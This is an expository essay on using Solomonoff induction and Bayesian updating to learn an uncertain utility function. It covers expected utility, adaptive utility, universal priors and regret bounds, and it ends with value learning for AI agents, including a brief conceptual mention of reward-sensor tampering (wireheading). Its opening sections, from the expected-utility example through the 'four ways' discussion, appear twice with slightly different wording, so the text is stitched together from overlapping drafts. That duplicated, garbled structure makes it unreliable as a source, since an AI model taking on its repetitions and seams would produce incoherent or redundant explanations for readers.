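# Solomonoff Induction and Learning One's Own Utility Function

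## What does it mean to be uncertain about one's own utility function?

A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to, normally assumes that the agent knows its own utility function and is unsure only about the world. That assumption often fails. People take up careers and discover they dislike what they expected to like, and a machine that serves someone may have to find out what that person wants.

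An agent that is uncertain about its own utility function can treat the true function as one more unknown. It assigns probabilities to the candidates and updates them on evidence using Bayes' rule. This requires a prior, which is a probability for each candidate before any evidence. Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s, provides one. Its prior gives some probability to every hypothesis a computer program can express, and favours those with short programs. Whether such a prior helps with values depends first on what there is to learn.

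### Utility and expected utility

Suppose someone is deciding whether to apply to medical school. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), work through a university application with invented numbers that will do here. Making the effort and getting in is worth 20, making the effort in vain is worth −10, and not applying is worth 0. The chance of getting in is 0.4. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

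EU(apply) = 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2

EU(do not apply) = 0

An agent that maximises expected utility applies. If we multiply every utility by 3 and add 5, the utilities of the outcomes become 65, −25 and 5, and the expected utilities become 11 for applying and 5 for not applying, so the agent still applies. Because probabilities add up to one, the expected value of *aU* + *b* is *a* times the expected value of *U*, plus *b*, for any positive number *a* and any number *b*. Such a change therefore never affects which of two options has the higher expected utility.

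Utility functions that differ only in their zero and unit are positive affine equivalents (much of the literature says "positive linear transformations"). They represent the same values, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit readings represent the same temperature. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) uses this comparison to show which statements about utility make sense. We can say that the gap between two outcomes is twice the gap between two others, but not that one outcome is four times as good as another, because that ratio can change when the scale does. So an agent that learns its utility function learns it only up to a choice of zero and unit. That choice is harmless until the agent averages over several utility functions.

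The numbers in a utility function come from choices between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example in which you like Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If you are indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that this works when an agent's preferences meet four conditions. The agent must be able to compare any two lotteries (completeness) and must rank them without cycles (transitivity). However bad an outcome is, a small enough chance of it must be worth taking for something better (continuity), and the choice between two lotteries must not depend on what they have in common (independence). Such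 an agent chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, and that function is unique up to positive affine equivalence.

### Bayes' rule

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, write Bayes' rule in its usual form: the probability of a hypothesis after the evidence is its prior probability, times the probability it gave to the evidence, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. If you write this down for two hypotheses A and B and divide one line by the other, the last term cancels, and what remains is the odds form:

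P(A | evidence) / P(B | evidence) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(evidence | A) / P(evidence | B)]

In words, the new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio.

Suppose our applicant wonders whether the medical course is harsh, with 40% of students dropping out, or mild, with 10% dropping out. She thinks mild is three times as likely, so the odds of harsh against mild are 1:3. She then meets a former student, picked at random, and learns that he dropped out. This is four times as probable if the course is harsh, so the odds move to 4:3, which makes the probability that it is harsh about 57%. If a second former student, picked independently, also dropped out, the odds move to 16:3, or about 84%.

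The same arithmetic would work if A and B were "I would value a doctor's life more" and "I would value a banker's life more", but the likelihoods would be harder to find. She can get them from dropout rates for the course, but she has no equally obvious way to work out how probable an observation would be if a particular utility function were hers.

### Four kinds of unsettled choice

Take a student who cannot decide between banking and medicine. Several quite different things could be going on.

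She may simply lack facts. Perhaps she knows exactly how she trades income against free evenings, but not what hours junior doctors work. When she finds out, her preference between the careers may reverse while her utility function stays the same. Strohmaier and Messerli call this a change in derived preferences, which ordinary decision theory already covers. In their example, you are indifferent between two lottery tickets until you learn which one is the winner.

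Or she may not know which utility function is hers. Even with a full description of both lives, she cannot tell which she would rank higher, although there is an answer. The economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot called their theory of this case "adaptive utility", and Houlding's *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility* (2008) worked out its foundations. Houlding distinguishes the unknown state of nature, which determines what a decision will lead to, from the agent's unknown "state of mind", which determines only how good that result is for her. She cannot choose her state of mind, and it stays fixed while she updates her beliefs about it by Bayes' rule. His running example is a shopper who has eaten many apples but never a banana. Looking at the banana, smelling it and asking her friends may each tell her something about her own preferences. Test drives similarly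 suggest that buyers don't already know how much they would like a car.

Uncertainty about one's utility function is not sharply distinct from uncertainty about facts. One could say that the shopper knows her utility function (she values pleasant tastes) but doesn't know how a banana will taste to her. Pettigrew accepts this redescription for ice cream, where the thing whose value stays constant is easy to name. He thinks it is much harder to name for a career, but I don't think anyone has to name it, because the agent faces the same calculation whether she is uncertain about the outcome or about the function that values it.

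## What does it mean to be uncertain about one's own utility function?

A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to, normally assumes that the agent knows its own utility function and is unsure only about the world. That assumption is often false. People start careers they expect to like and discover that they dislike them, and a machine that serves someone may have to find out what that person wants.

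An agent that is uncertain about its utility function can treat the true function as one more unknown. It assigns a probability to each candidate and uses Bayes' rule to update those probabilities as evidence arrives. This requires a prior, which is a probability for each candidate before any evidence. Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s, offers a prior that gives some probability to every hypothesis a computer program can express and favours those with short programs. Whether this prior helps an agent learn its values depends partly on what there is to learn.

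### Utility and expected utility

Suppose someone is deciding whether to apply to medical school. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), work through a university application with invented numbers that will do here. Making the effort and getting in is worth 20, making the effort in vain is worth −10, and not applying is worth 0. The chance of getting in is 0.4. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome's probability as its weight:

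EU(apply) = 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2

EU(do not apply) = 0

An agent that maximises expected utility applies. Multiplying every utility by 3 and adding 5 changes the utilities of the outcomes to 65, −25 and 5, and the expected utilities to 11 and 5, so the agent still applies. Because probabilities add up to one, the expected value of *aU* + *b* is *a* times the expected value of *U*, plus *b*, so the ranking of the options stays the same for any positive number *a* and any number *b*.

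Utility functions that differ only in this way are positive affine equivalents (much of the literature says "positive linear transformations"). They represent the same values, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit readings represent the same temperature. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, uses this comparison to identify which statements about utility make sense. It makes sense to say that the gap between two outcomes is twice the gap between two others, but not that one outcome is four times as good as another, because that ratio depends on the scale. So an agent that learns its utility function learns it only up to a choice of zero and unit. This choice doesn't matter when there is only one function, but it does when the agent averages over several.

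The numbers can come from choices between gambles. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), you like Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If you are indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that this works if the agent's preferences meet four conditions. The agent must be able to compare any two lotteries (completeness) and must rank them without cycles (transitivity). No outcome may be so bad that even a tiny chance of it always outweighs a gain (continuity), and the choice between two lotteries must not depend on what they have in common (independence). An agent whose preferences meet all four conditions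 chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, and that function is unique up to positive affine equivalence.

### Bayes' rule

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, write Bayes' rule in its usual form: the probability of a hypothesis after the evidence is its prior probability, times the probability it gave to the evidence, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. Write this down for two hypotheses A and B, divide one line by the other, and the last term cancels. What remains is the odds form:

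P(A | evidence) / P(B | evidence) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(evidence | A) / P(evidence | B)]

In words, the new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio.

Suppose our applicant wonders whether the medical course is harsh, with 40% of students dropping out, or mild, with 10% dropping out. She thinks mild is three times as likely, so the odds of harsh against mild are 1:3. She then meets a random former student, who turns out to have dropped out. That is four times as probable if the course is harsh, so the odds move to 4:3, a probability of about 57%. A second, unconnected dropout moves them to 16:3, or about 84%.

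The same arithmetic would work if A and B were "I value a doctor's life more" and "I value a banker's life more", but the likelihoods are harder to find. She can get them from dropout rates for the course, but she has no equally obvious source for the probability of an observation given that a particular utility function is hers.

### Four ways to be undecided

Take a student who cannot decide between banking and medicine. Several quite different things could be going on.

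She may lack facts. Perhaps she knows exactly how she trades income against free evenings, but not what hours junior doctors work. When she finds out, her preference between the careers may flip even though her utility function has not changed. Ordinary decision theory already covers this kind of change, which Strohmaier and Messerli call a change in derived preferences. In their example, you are indifferent between two lottery tickets until you learn which one is the winner.

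Or she may not know which utility function is hers. Even with a full description of both lives, she cannot tell which she ranks higher, although there is an answer. The economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a theory of this case, called "adaptive utility", and Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, worked on its foundations. Houlding distinguishes two unknowns. The state of nature determines what a decision will lead to, and the agent's "state of mind" determines only how good that result is for her. She cannot choose her state of mind, and it stays fixed while she updates her beliefs about it by Bayes' rule. In the running example, a shopper has eaten many apples but never a banana. Looking at the banana, smelling it or asking her friends may tell her something about her own preferences. Test drives suggest that car buyers,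 too, don't already know how much they would like the car.

There is no sharp boundary between uncertainty about one's utility function and uncertainty about facts. One could say that the shopper knows her utility function (she values pleasant tastes) but doesn't know how a banana will taste to her. Pettigrew accepts this kind of redescription for ice cream, where the thing whose value stays constant is easy to name, but finds it less obvious what that thing would be in a choice of career.

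Some philosophers doubt that a person can be unsure of her own preferences at all. *Uncertain preferences in rational decision* (2020) argues that she can, partly by appealing to gradual change: if a preference slowly turns into its opposite, at some stages it is reasonable to be unsure which way it points. L. A. Paul raises the opposite worry, that the uncertainty may be too deep to reason with. *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I* (2014) explains that anyone who uses expected utility as advice seems to need access to her own utilities. Paul argues that for some choices, including a switch of career, nobody has that access beforehand, because only the experience teaches what it is like. Strohmaier and Messerli report one reply, that testimony can inform you of an experience's value without conveying how it feels. A Bayesian needs less than Paul demands, because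 she can assign a probability to each candidate utility function and update on testimony that is even slightly more probable under one than under another.

Values can also change. Pettigrew's Aneri is choosing between the police and a job in conservation. She knows what she values now, and she knows that police work would probably make her value conformity more. More evidence about either set of values would not tell her which set she should use to decide. Learning differs from this kind of change because a Bayesian learner cannot foresee the direction of her own revisions. If she could, she would already have made them. Pettigrew's Effie, aged 20, passes this test. She gives equal probability to two utility functions, one of which rates an army career at 9 and the other at 1, while both rate civilian life at 5, so her expected utility from enlisting is 5. By 30 she will be 90% sure of one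 function or the other, and enlisting will look worth 8.2 or 1.8. She thinks the two equally likely, and their average is 5, the same as her estimate today. Fernando fails the test. He wants to give part of his pension to charity but knows that on retirement he will prefer to give it to his children, a change he should already have made if it were learning.

Finally, the student may have no settled values on the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses whether an agent must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Most decision theorists require only that an incomplete set of preferences could be completed coherently. But there may be many coherent ways to complete it, and then no evidence could show that one of them had been hers all along. Of the four situations, only the unknown utility function is plainly a problem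 of learning what one values.

### What would make a utility function the true one

Learning needs a target, and "true" could mean at least three things here.

An agent's utility function could mean the function that describes its dispositions to choose. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem makes this precise, and an agent can be unsure how it would choose. But on this reading, a choice the agent makes out of panic counts as evidence of its values just as any other choice does. Some people also have no such function. Many prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. This is the Allais paradox, and no utility function over the prizes fits both choices, because the second pair is just the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from both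 options.

An agent's "own utility function" could instead mean the one it would endorse on reflection. One way to model this is with second-order utilities, which rate the utility functions one might have. In Pettigrew's example, Giang values seriousness and not frivolity, but wishes he valued frivolity a little more. Pettigrew sees no principled reason why the second-order wish should take priority. Giang could resolve the conflict by revising either attitude, and if his values are already coherent, it is unclear by whose standards reflection would improve them. This is a fair objection to calling the endorsed function better, but a weaker objection to the idea that the agent could learn it, provided that reflection would lead to a single function.

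Something outside the agent could also fix the true function. Pettigrew considers a version of this for people, on which there is one objectively correct utility function and a person's values are her best estimate of it (Effie's numbers come from his discussion). He rejects it as an extreme and implausible objectivism. For an artificial agent, the idea doesn't require objectivism, since a designer can stipulate that the function to maximise is the one that matches a certain person's wishes. This is mostly what uncertainty about one's own utility function means in papers on artificial agents. Armstrong and colleagues start from the difficulty of writing down a scoring rule that captures what a user wants, which has led to interest in agents that learn the rule from people. The phrase "its own utility function" is slightly odd here, because the agent is learning about somebody else, but this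 also makes the unknown function an ordinary fact about the world.

### Histories, environments and policies

An agent that learns as it acts takes an action a₁, receives an observation o₁, takes an action a₂, and so on. The sequence so far is its history, *h* = a₁o₁a₂o₂… A policy π is a rule for what the agent does after each history. An environment μ is a hypothesis that gives the probability of each next observation after any history and action. Multiplying the probabilities along the sequence gives P(*h* | π, μ), the probability of the whole history. The utility function *U* now applies to complete histories (Armstrong and colleagues call it a reward function), and a policy's expected utility in an environment is the sum of P(*h* | π, μ) × *U*(*h*) over all complete histories.

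A value specification η gives, for each possible environment, the true utility function or the probability that each candidate is the true one. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate it with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The action is the choice of parent and the observation is the answer. Suppose the parents are sure to agree, and the child thinks "banker" and "doctor" equally likely. There are then two environments, one for each answer, and η assigns the matching utility function to each. Asking either parent reveals the environment and therefore the true utility function, because the choice of parent cannot change the answer.

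Each of these examples began with a short list of hypotheses, which may omit the true one. Suppose the student considers only the banker's function and the doctor's, but she values teaching above both. Teaching then has a prior probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it. Her experience will still shift the odds between banking and medicine, and she will end up confident in whichever wrong candidate fits better, perhaps nearly certain of it. Evidence can overcome a prior that is small but not zero. If teaching starts at one in a million, twenty observations that are each twice as probable under it as under its rivals multiply its odds by about a million, making them roughly even.

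A prior that excludes no computable hypothesis, meaning one whose probabilities a program could calculate, is appealing because it gives the true hypothesis some weight if that hypothesis is computable. Even with such a prior, observations can't distinguish two hypotheses that give every observation the same probability, since the likelihood ratio is always one. There are too many computable hypotheses to list by hand, so Solomonoff's universal prior uses the programs themselves as the list and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length.

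## How does Solomonoff induction assign and update probabilities?

Solomonoff induction is a method for predicting a sequence of bits, and it is simplest to explain without actions or utilities. The bits arrive one at a time, and before each one the predictor assigns a probability to 0 and a probability to 1. Using bits loses nothing important, because a computer can store text, images and measurements as bits.

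### Programs as hypotheses

Each hypothesis is a program for a monotone Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads its program from an input tape, calculates on a work tape, and writes to an output tape. It can't change a bit once it has written it to the output tape, so the beginning of the output can be checked against the data even if the program runs forever and prints an endless sequence.

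A universal machine U can imitate any other machine T. Each T is described by a string of bits, ⟨T⟩. When U reads ⟨T⟩ followed by some input, it prints whatever T would print on that input. An interpreter for a programming language does the same on an ordinary computer.

In the notation of Hutter (2011), in *Universal Learning Theory*, Solomonoff's probability that the data begin with the string x is

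M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the programs p that make U's output begin with x,

where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. A program counts only if U has read all of it, and nothing after it, when U prints the last bit of x. No program in the sum is then the beginning of another, which ensures that the weights add up to at most one (Kraft's inequality).

If fair coin tosses determine the bits on U's input tape, any particular 10-bit program turns up with probability 2^(−10), and M(x) is the probability that U's output begins with x. Short programs get more weight because coin tosses are more likely to produce them.

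To predict the next bit, the method divides one of these sums by another:

M(1 | x) = M(x1) / M(x)

This is Bayes' rule for hypotheses that give each observation a probability of one or zero. Programs that contradict the data get probability zero, and the rest keep their relative weights.

### A worked example

Take a toy machine on which only four programs print anything. It is not universal, but the arithmetic is the same.

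| Program | Input | Length in bits | Output | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 00 | 2 | 11111111… | 4/16 |
| B | 010 | 3 | 110110110… | 2/16 |
| C | 0110 | 4 | 11001100… | 1/16 |
| D | 0111 | 4 | 11, then nothing | 1/16 |

Suppose the first two bits are 11. All four programs' output begins with 11, so M(11) = 8/16. For the third bit, A prints 1, B and C print 0, and D prints nothing. The probability of a 1 is therefore 4/8, and the probability of a 0 is 3/8. The remaining 1/8 is D's weight, which counts toward neither bit.

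The third bit is 0, which eliminates A and D. B and C remain at odds of 2:1, so their probabilities are now 2/3 and 1/3. B prints 1 next and C prints 0, so the probability that the next bit is 1 is 2/3. If the fourth bit is 0, only C is left, and the toy predictor assigns probability 1 to the rest of C's output. A predictor that uses a universal machine never reaches this certainty, because infinitely many programs agree with any finite stretch of data.

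### Why the probabilities may not add up to one

Program D makes M a semimeasure. In a probability measure, the probabilities of x0 and x1 add up to the probability of x, but under M they can add up to less, because some programs print x and then stop. We can't reliably filter out these programs, because Alan Turing's result on the halting problem implies that no procedure can determine for every program whether it will go on printing. Leonid Levin, who made Solomonoff's idea rigorous around 1970, therefore allowed semimeasures as hypotheses alongside proper measures.

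*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) treats the semimeasure as mainly a formal necessity. It makes M lower semicomputable, meaning that a program can approximate M(x) from below, but no program can calculate it exactly. Solomonoff also described a way to rescale M so that the probabilities do add up to one.

### The same prior as a Bayesian mixture

So far each hypothesis has been a program that prints one fixed sequence, but M also includes random processes, which can model noisy data. For example, suppose a machine T reads its input two bits at a time and prints 0 if both are 0, and 1 otherwise. On random input, T behaves like a biased coin that comes up 1 three-quarters of the time. If ⟨T⟩ is 30 bits long, random input to U begins with ⟨T⟩ with probability 2^(−30), and U then behaves like the same coin. So M includes that coin as a hypothesis, with a weight of at least 2^(−30).

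The same reasoning covers every hypothesis that some machine can turn random bits into, and these are exactly the lower semicomputable semimeasures. One can therefore write the universal prior as a mixture:

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) × ν(x), with w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

Here ν ranges over all those hypotheses, and K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, the length of the shortest program that specifies it. ξ and M agree up to a constant factor. Hutter traces the weights to two old maxims. Epicurus advised keeping every explanation that fits the evidence, so every weight is positive. Occam's razor favours the simpler explanation, so the weights fall as K(ν) increases.

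Statistical priors give every hypothesis a positive weight less often than one might expect. In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, Hutter (2007) considers an observer who wants to know whether all ravens are black and gives equal prior density to every possible proportion of black ravens. After the observer sees 100 black ravens, the probability that the next one is black is 101/102. But the probability that every raven in an infinite population is black is still zero, because this continuous prior gives each exact proportion zero probability. If the observer instead puts half the prior on "all ravens are black" and spreads the other half evenly, 100 black ravens raise that hypothesis's probability to 101/102. The universal prior similarly gives every computable proportion a positive probability.

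### Dominance and the regret bound

The property behind the main guarantees is dominance. A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them, so for every hypothesis ν and every string x,

ξ(x) ≥ w(ν) × ν(x).

*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) gives the matching statement for M, in which the weight is 2 to the minus length of ⟨T⟩.

This leads quickly to a bound on how badly the mixture can predict. Log loss scores a predictor by −log₂ of the probability it gave to the bit that occurred. A probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and a probability of 1/1024 costs ten. Because the probabilities of successive bits multiply, their losses add, and a predictor's total loss on x is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the whole string. The mixture's regret against ν is its extra loss:

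−log₂ ξ(x) − (−log₂ ν(x)) = log₂ [ν(x) / ξ(x)] ≤ log₂ [1 / w(ν)] = −log₂ w(ν)

The inequality follows directly from dominance. If ν has a prior weight of 2^(−10), the mixture's total loss exceeds ν's by at most 10 bits, however long the data sequence is. The proof requires no assumptions about where the data come from, so the bound holds even if an adversary picks them.

In the toy example, program C predicted 1100 perfectly, so it had no loss. The mixture lost 1 bit on the first two symbols combined, about 1.42 bits on the third and about 1.58 on the fourth. Its total loss was 4 bits, exactly the length of C.

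When one hypothesis predicts every bit correctly, the number of mistakes is also limited. Suppose the predictor always bets on the more probable bit. Whenever it is wrong, the bit that occurred had a probability of at most 1/2, so the mistake adds at least one bit of loss. If the perfect hypothesis has weight 2^(−10), the total loss is at most ten bits, so the predictor makes at most ten mistakes.

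The bound doesn't specify when the mistakes will occur. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, describes the convergence as fast because the number of errors is small, but also slow because, on a computable sequence, the probability M assigns to the wrong next bit shrinks more slowly than any computable function. After a long run of 1s, for instance, M must still give some weight to short programs that print 1s up to an enormous but easily described position and then switch to 0s.

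In 1978, Solomonoff proved a similar result for noisy sources. If the true source μ is computable, the squared differences between M's next-bit probabilities and those of μ, summed over all time, have an expected total of at most K(μ) × ln 2, plus a constant. Ignoring the constant, this bound is about 69 for a source that takes 100 bits to specify. M's probability that the next bit is 1 would then be off by more than 0.1 fewer than 7,000 times, on average, in an endless sequence.

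### Predictive consistency

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a more general convergence theorem in 1962. Let P be the true source and Q the predictor, and suppose that Q gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under P. Then, with P-probability one, the largest difference between P's and Q's probabilities for any future event, given the data so far, goes to zero as the data grow. These events include ones that depend on the whole infinite future, such as "no white raven will ever appear".

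A mixture that dominates P meets the theorem's condition because it gives any event with positive probability under P at least w(P) times that probability. As Leike explains, M's predictions therefore converge in this strong sense to those of every computable probability measure.

The theorem covers only computable sources, and Sterkenburg thinks the assumption that nature is computable is hard to evaluate. If the assumption is false, M can still predict well. Leike considers a coin whose bias is an incomputable number. M gives zero probability to the long-run frequency being exactly that number, so strong convergence fails. But M still predicts individual tosses well nearly all the time, because there are computable biases arbitrarily close to the true one.

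Convergence with probability one also allows exceptions. Sterkenburg notes that for any two universal priors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. The theorem also covers only predictions, so the posterior may stay split between hypotheses that make the same predictions. This matters much more when the unknown is a utility function.

### The choice of machine

Everything above began with "fix a universal machine U", and there are infinitely many to choose from. The standard reassurance is the invariance theorem. If V is another universal machine, then U can run V's programs by first reading an interpreter for V. Suppose that interpreter is c bits long. Then for every string x,

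K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c and M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−c) × M_V(x),

and the same holds the other way round with another constant. The constants depend on the two machines but not on x, so a change of machine adds only a fixed number of bits to the regret bound.

The constant can be large even though it is fixed. For any string s of a million random-looking bits, one can build a machine that prints s when its input starts with 0 and passes the rest of the input to U when it starts with 1. This machine is also universal. Every program for U becomes just one bit longer on it, while the shortest program for s shrinks from about a million bits to one. Sterkenburg points out that the constant is harmless if one fixes two machines and lets the data grow, but if one fixes the data and then picks the machines, the ratio between the two probabilities can be anything.

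In the toy example, an interpreter that swaps the inputs of A and C gives C the two-bit program. After 110, B and C are still the only hypotheses left, but C now has twice the weight of B. The probability that the next bit is 0 is therefore 2/3 instead of 1/3, even though the hypotheses and the data are the same. One more bit ends the disagreement here, but with realistic interpreters it could last for thousands of bits.

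Researchers have tried several ways to handle this problem. In his 2011 article, Hutter accepts that predictions from sequences shorter than a typical interpreter can be arbitrary. He suggests putting all of one's background knowledge before the data so that the sequence is never short. This should help with ordinary programming languages, whose interpreters are short compared with the scientific record, but not with a machine that someone has rigged to favor particular predictions.

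*Realism about the external world* (2026) uses a stricter standard and counts a prediction only if it holds on every universal machine. For example, after n 1s in a row, the probability of another 1 approaches one as n grows. However, such predictions never specify how large n has to be for the probability to get close to its limit.

One might also average over machines instead of picking one. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) finds that priors built this way form the same class as the ordinary universal priors if the average includes all universal machines. Averaging therefore replaces the choice of machine with a choice of weights on machines. Leike says, in effect, that prediction eventually succeeds even on a terrible machine, but every guarantee for a finite amount of data depends on the machine.

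### Does simplicity do any work?

Sterkenburg argues that Solomonoff induction's predictive guarantees come from dominance, not from its preference for short programs. Advocates often credit that preference and present the method as a vindication of Occam's razor, but the proof of the regret bound used only the fact that w(ν) is positive. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem likewise needs only that the mixture rules out nothing the true source allows. Any list of positive weights that sum to at most one gives dominance, whatever the program lengths.

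He adds that the link with simplicity is partly a matter of presentation. In the coin-tossing definition, U's input comes from fair coin tosses, so a program's probability depends on its length. But a biased coin yields exactly the same class of universal priors, as does any computable random source that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability. Two programs of equal length may then have very different probabilities. Moreover, for any probability distribution there is a code that gives the more probable strings shorter descriptions, so every predictor favours simplicity under some definition of "simple".

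When infinitely many hypotheses share one unit of probability, their weights must shrink somewhere down the list. For example, at most 1,024 hypotheses can have a weight of 2^(−10) or more. But this doesn't require the list to run from simple to complex.

Hutter's 2007 paper gives a better reply, based on the size of the bound. Suppose a critic proposes different weights w′, and a program of k bits can approximate them from below. Then the universal weight of every hypothesis is at least about 2^(−k) times the critic's weight, so the universal prior does at most about k bits worse than the critic's. Hutter also notes that, for most sources, errors in proportion to K(μ) are unavoidable. The universal weights are therefore close to the best available, at least for someone who doesn't know in advance which hypotheses to favour. However, this argument again relies on dominance, applied to priors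 instead of hypotheses, and k depends on the machine.

Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, defend the method differently, by deriving it from four demands on how a predictor behaves:

- Computability: the predictor must name a program that generates its prediction, so the alternatives it considers are programs.
- Rationality: it must accept and reject bets consistently. If it accepts two bets it must accept them together, and it must never turn down a sure gain. A predictor that meets these conditions acts as if it had probabilities for the programs.
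- Indifference: before any data, it must treat 0 and 1 as equally likely at each step of a program's code. A program of length ℓ then gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ).
- Time consistency: an observation that agrees with its prediction must not change its mind. The surviving programs then keep their relative weights, as B and C did above.

Sunehag and Hutter derive the preference for simplicity from indifference, which seems a more modest assumption. But indifference depends on the code, as their example of a box containing an apple, an orange or a carrot shows. The carrot has a probability of 1/2 if the first bit of the code separates fruit from vegetables, but 1/3 if each item has its own letter. Sunehag and Hutter respond by allowing only codes based on universal machines, which still leaves the choice of machine open. Their derivation explains where the weights come from once a machine is chosen,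 and Sterkenburg could accept all of it.

In the newest reply, *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) abandon the idea of absolute simplicity. They agree that any prior can be seen as a preference for simplicity, but argue that a learner needs some preference. Their example is an unknown function whose inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18. The learner sees that it sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Of the 19^16 functions that fit, one in 19 sends 0 to any given value, so a learner that began with equal weights on all functions has learned nothing about the output for 0.

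This example also shows the limits of dominance. The equal-weights learner gives every function a positive weight, 19^(−19), so its mixture dominates them all. But the resulting regret bound is about 81 bits, the same as the loss from guessing all 19 values blindly. Sterkenburg is right that dominance is enough for eventual convergence. How much data this takes depends on the weights, and if the data never distinguish between two hypotheses, their prior weights always determine which one the learner favors.

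Ebtekar and colleagues propose replacing simplicity with accessibility from an "information vantage point", which is everything the learner can already look up. They give the universal machine a second tape that holds this background information, and weight programs by their length on that machine. If the learner has access to a better programming language, it can find that language on the tape, so the choice of machine matters less. They then prove that, up to a constant, another predictor can beat this one by at most the number of bits that knowing its code would save someone predicting the same data from the same vantage point. A predictor with next year's sports results written into it can therefore win by a lot. The older bound, which depends on code length, would also have allowed a large win for a predictor whose code is long because it contains irrelevant random numbers, but the new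 bound rules this out.

This improves on the older bound and gives a reason to prefer some weights to others that doesn't rely on simplicity in the abstract. But it only guarantees how well the learner does relative to competing predictors, so the learner could still be far from the truth. If the correct hypothesis takes a long program to specify even given all the background information, the learner starts with very little weight on it and may need a great deal of data to overcome this.

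## What makes an experience evidence about a utility function?

In 2022 Ivan Vendrov defended building AI systems that are unsure what people want and that keep a probability for each possible human utility function. The critics' main example was a system that gave the true function a probability of zero. Vendrov replied that a prior without this fault is easy to describe: "just take the Solomonoff prior over programs". He thought an agent that reasoned with such a prior might be intractably hard to build, but he considered that a separate problem.

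A sceptical commenter asked what the inputs and outputs of these programs would be. The commenter imagined an agent with a set of programs that are each supposed to output the true utility, and with some experience, such as camera images, introspective memories and memories of its past actions. The commenter then asked, "how do you compute the likelihood ratios to apply to those programs?"

The programs' inputs and outputs are easy to specify, but the likelihood ratios are much harder to find. Armstrong and colleagues use a complete history as the input and a number as the output. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) uses the state of the environment as the input instead. In both cases, one can list the programs and weight them by length.

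### Why the prior alone teaches nothing

In the toy example of Solomonoff induction, program A printed only 1s, so a single 0 in the data eliminated it. This worked because the program's output and the data were both strings of bits. A program for a utility function might output 7 for a history in which our applicant becomes a doctor and 4 for one in which she becomes a banker. But she observes lectures, tired colleagues and payslips rather than these numbers, and the program doesn't specify how probable any of those observations are.

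Suppose the agent uses one universal prior for utility functions and another for environments, with nothing to connect them. Each pair (*U*, μ) then has the prior weight *w*(*U*) × *w*(μ), where the weights *w*(*U*) add up to one. After a history *h*, Bayes' rule multiplies this by P(*h* | μ), the probability of the observations in *h* given the actions. To get the probability of *U* alone, add up the pairs that contain it:

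P(*U* | *h*) = *w*(*U*) × [Σ *w*(μ) P(*h* | μ)] / [Σ *w*(μ) P(*h* | μ)] = *w*(*U*)

Both sums run over all environments, so they cancel. The agent can learn physics, dropout rates and the working hours of junior doctors without changing its beliefs about its values at all. The regret bound doesn't help, because it limits the agent's errors in predicting its observations, and this agent may already predict them very well.

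Everitt and Hutter give about the simplest possible connection. In their model, a "principal" looks at the state *s* of the environment and sends the agent a reward equal to the true utility of that state. The probability of receiving the reward *r* is therefore 1 under any utility function with *u*(*s*) = *r* and 0 under all others. This likelihood model allows observations to eliminate programs again. If an agent doesn't know which chess positions count as wins and receives a reward of 1, it can discard every function that gives the current position some other value.

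But the model works only if the number that reaches the agent is the utility. If someone alters the reward sensor so that it always reads 1, that reading is certain under every candidate function, so it is evidence for none of them. An agent that kept using the original likelihoods would still conclude that it had reached a state with a utility of 1. A likelihood model therefore has to describe how the signal reaches the agent, as well as which utilities would produce it.

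### Making values a fact about the environment

A more general repair puts the universal prior on environments only and uses a value specification η to assign each environment its true utility function. The environment is everything that produces the agent's observations, including the people an artificial agent serves. For a person, it can include her own body and feelings.

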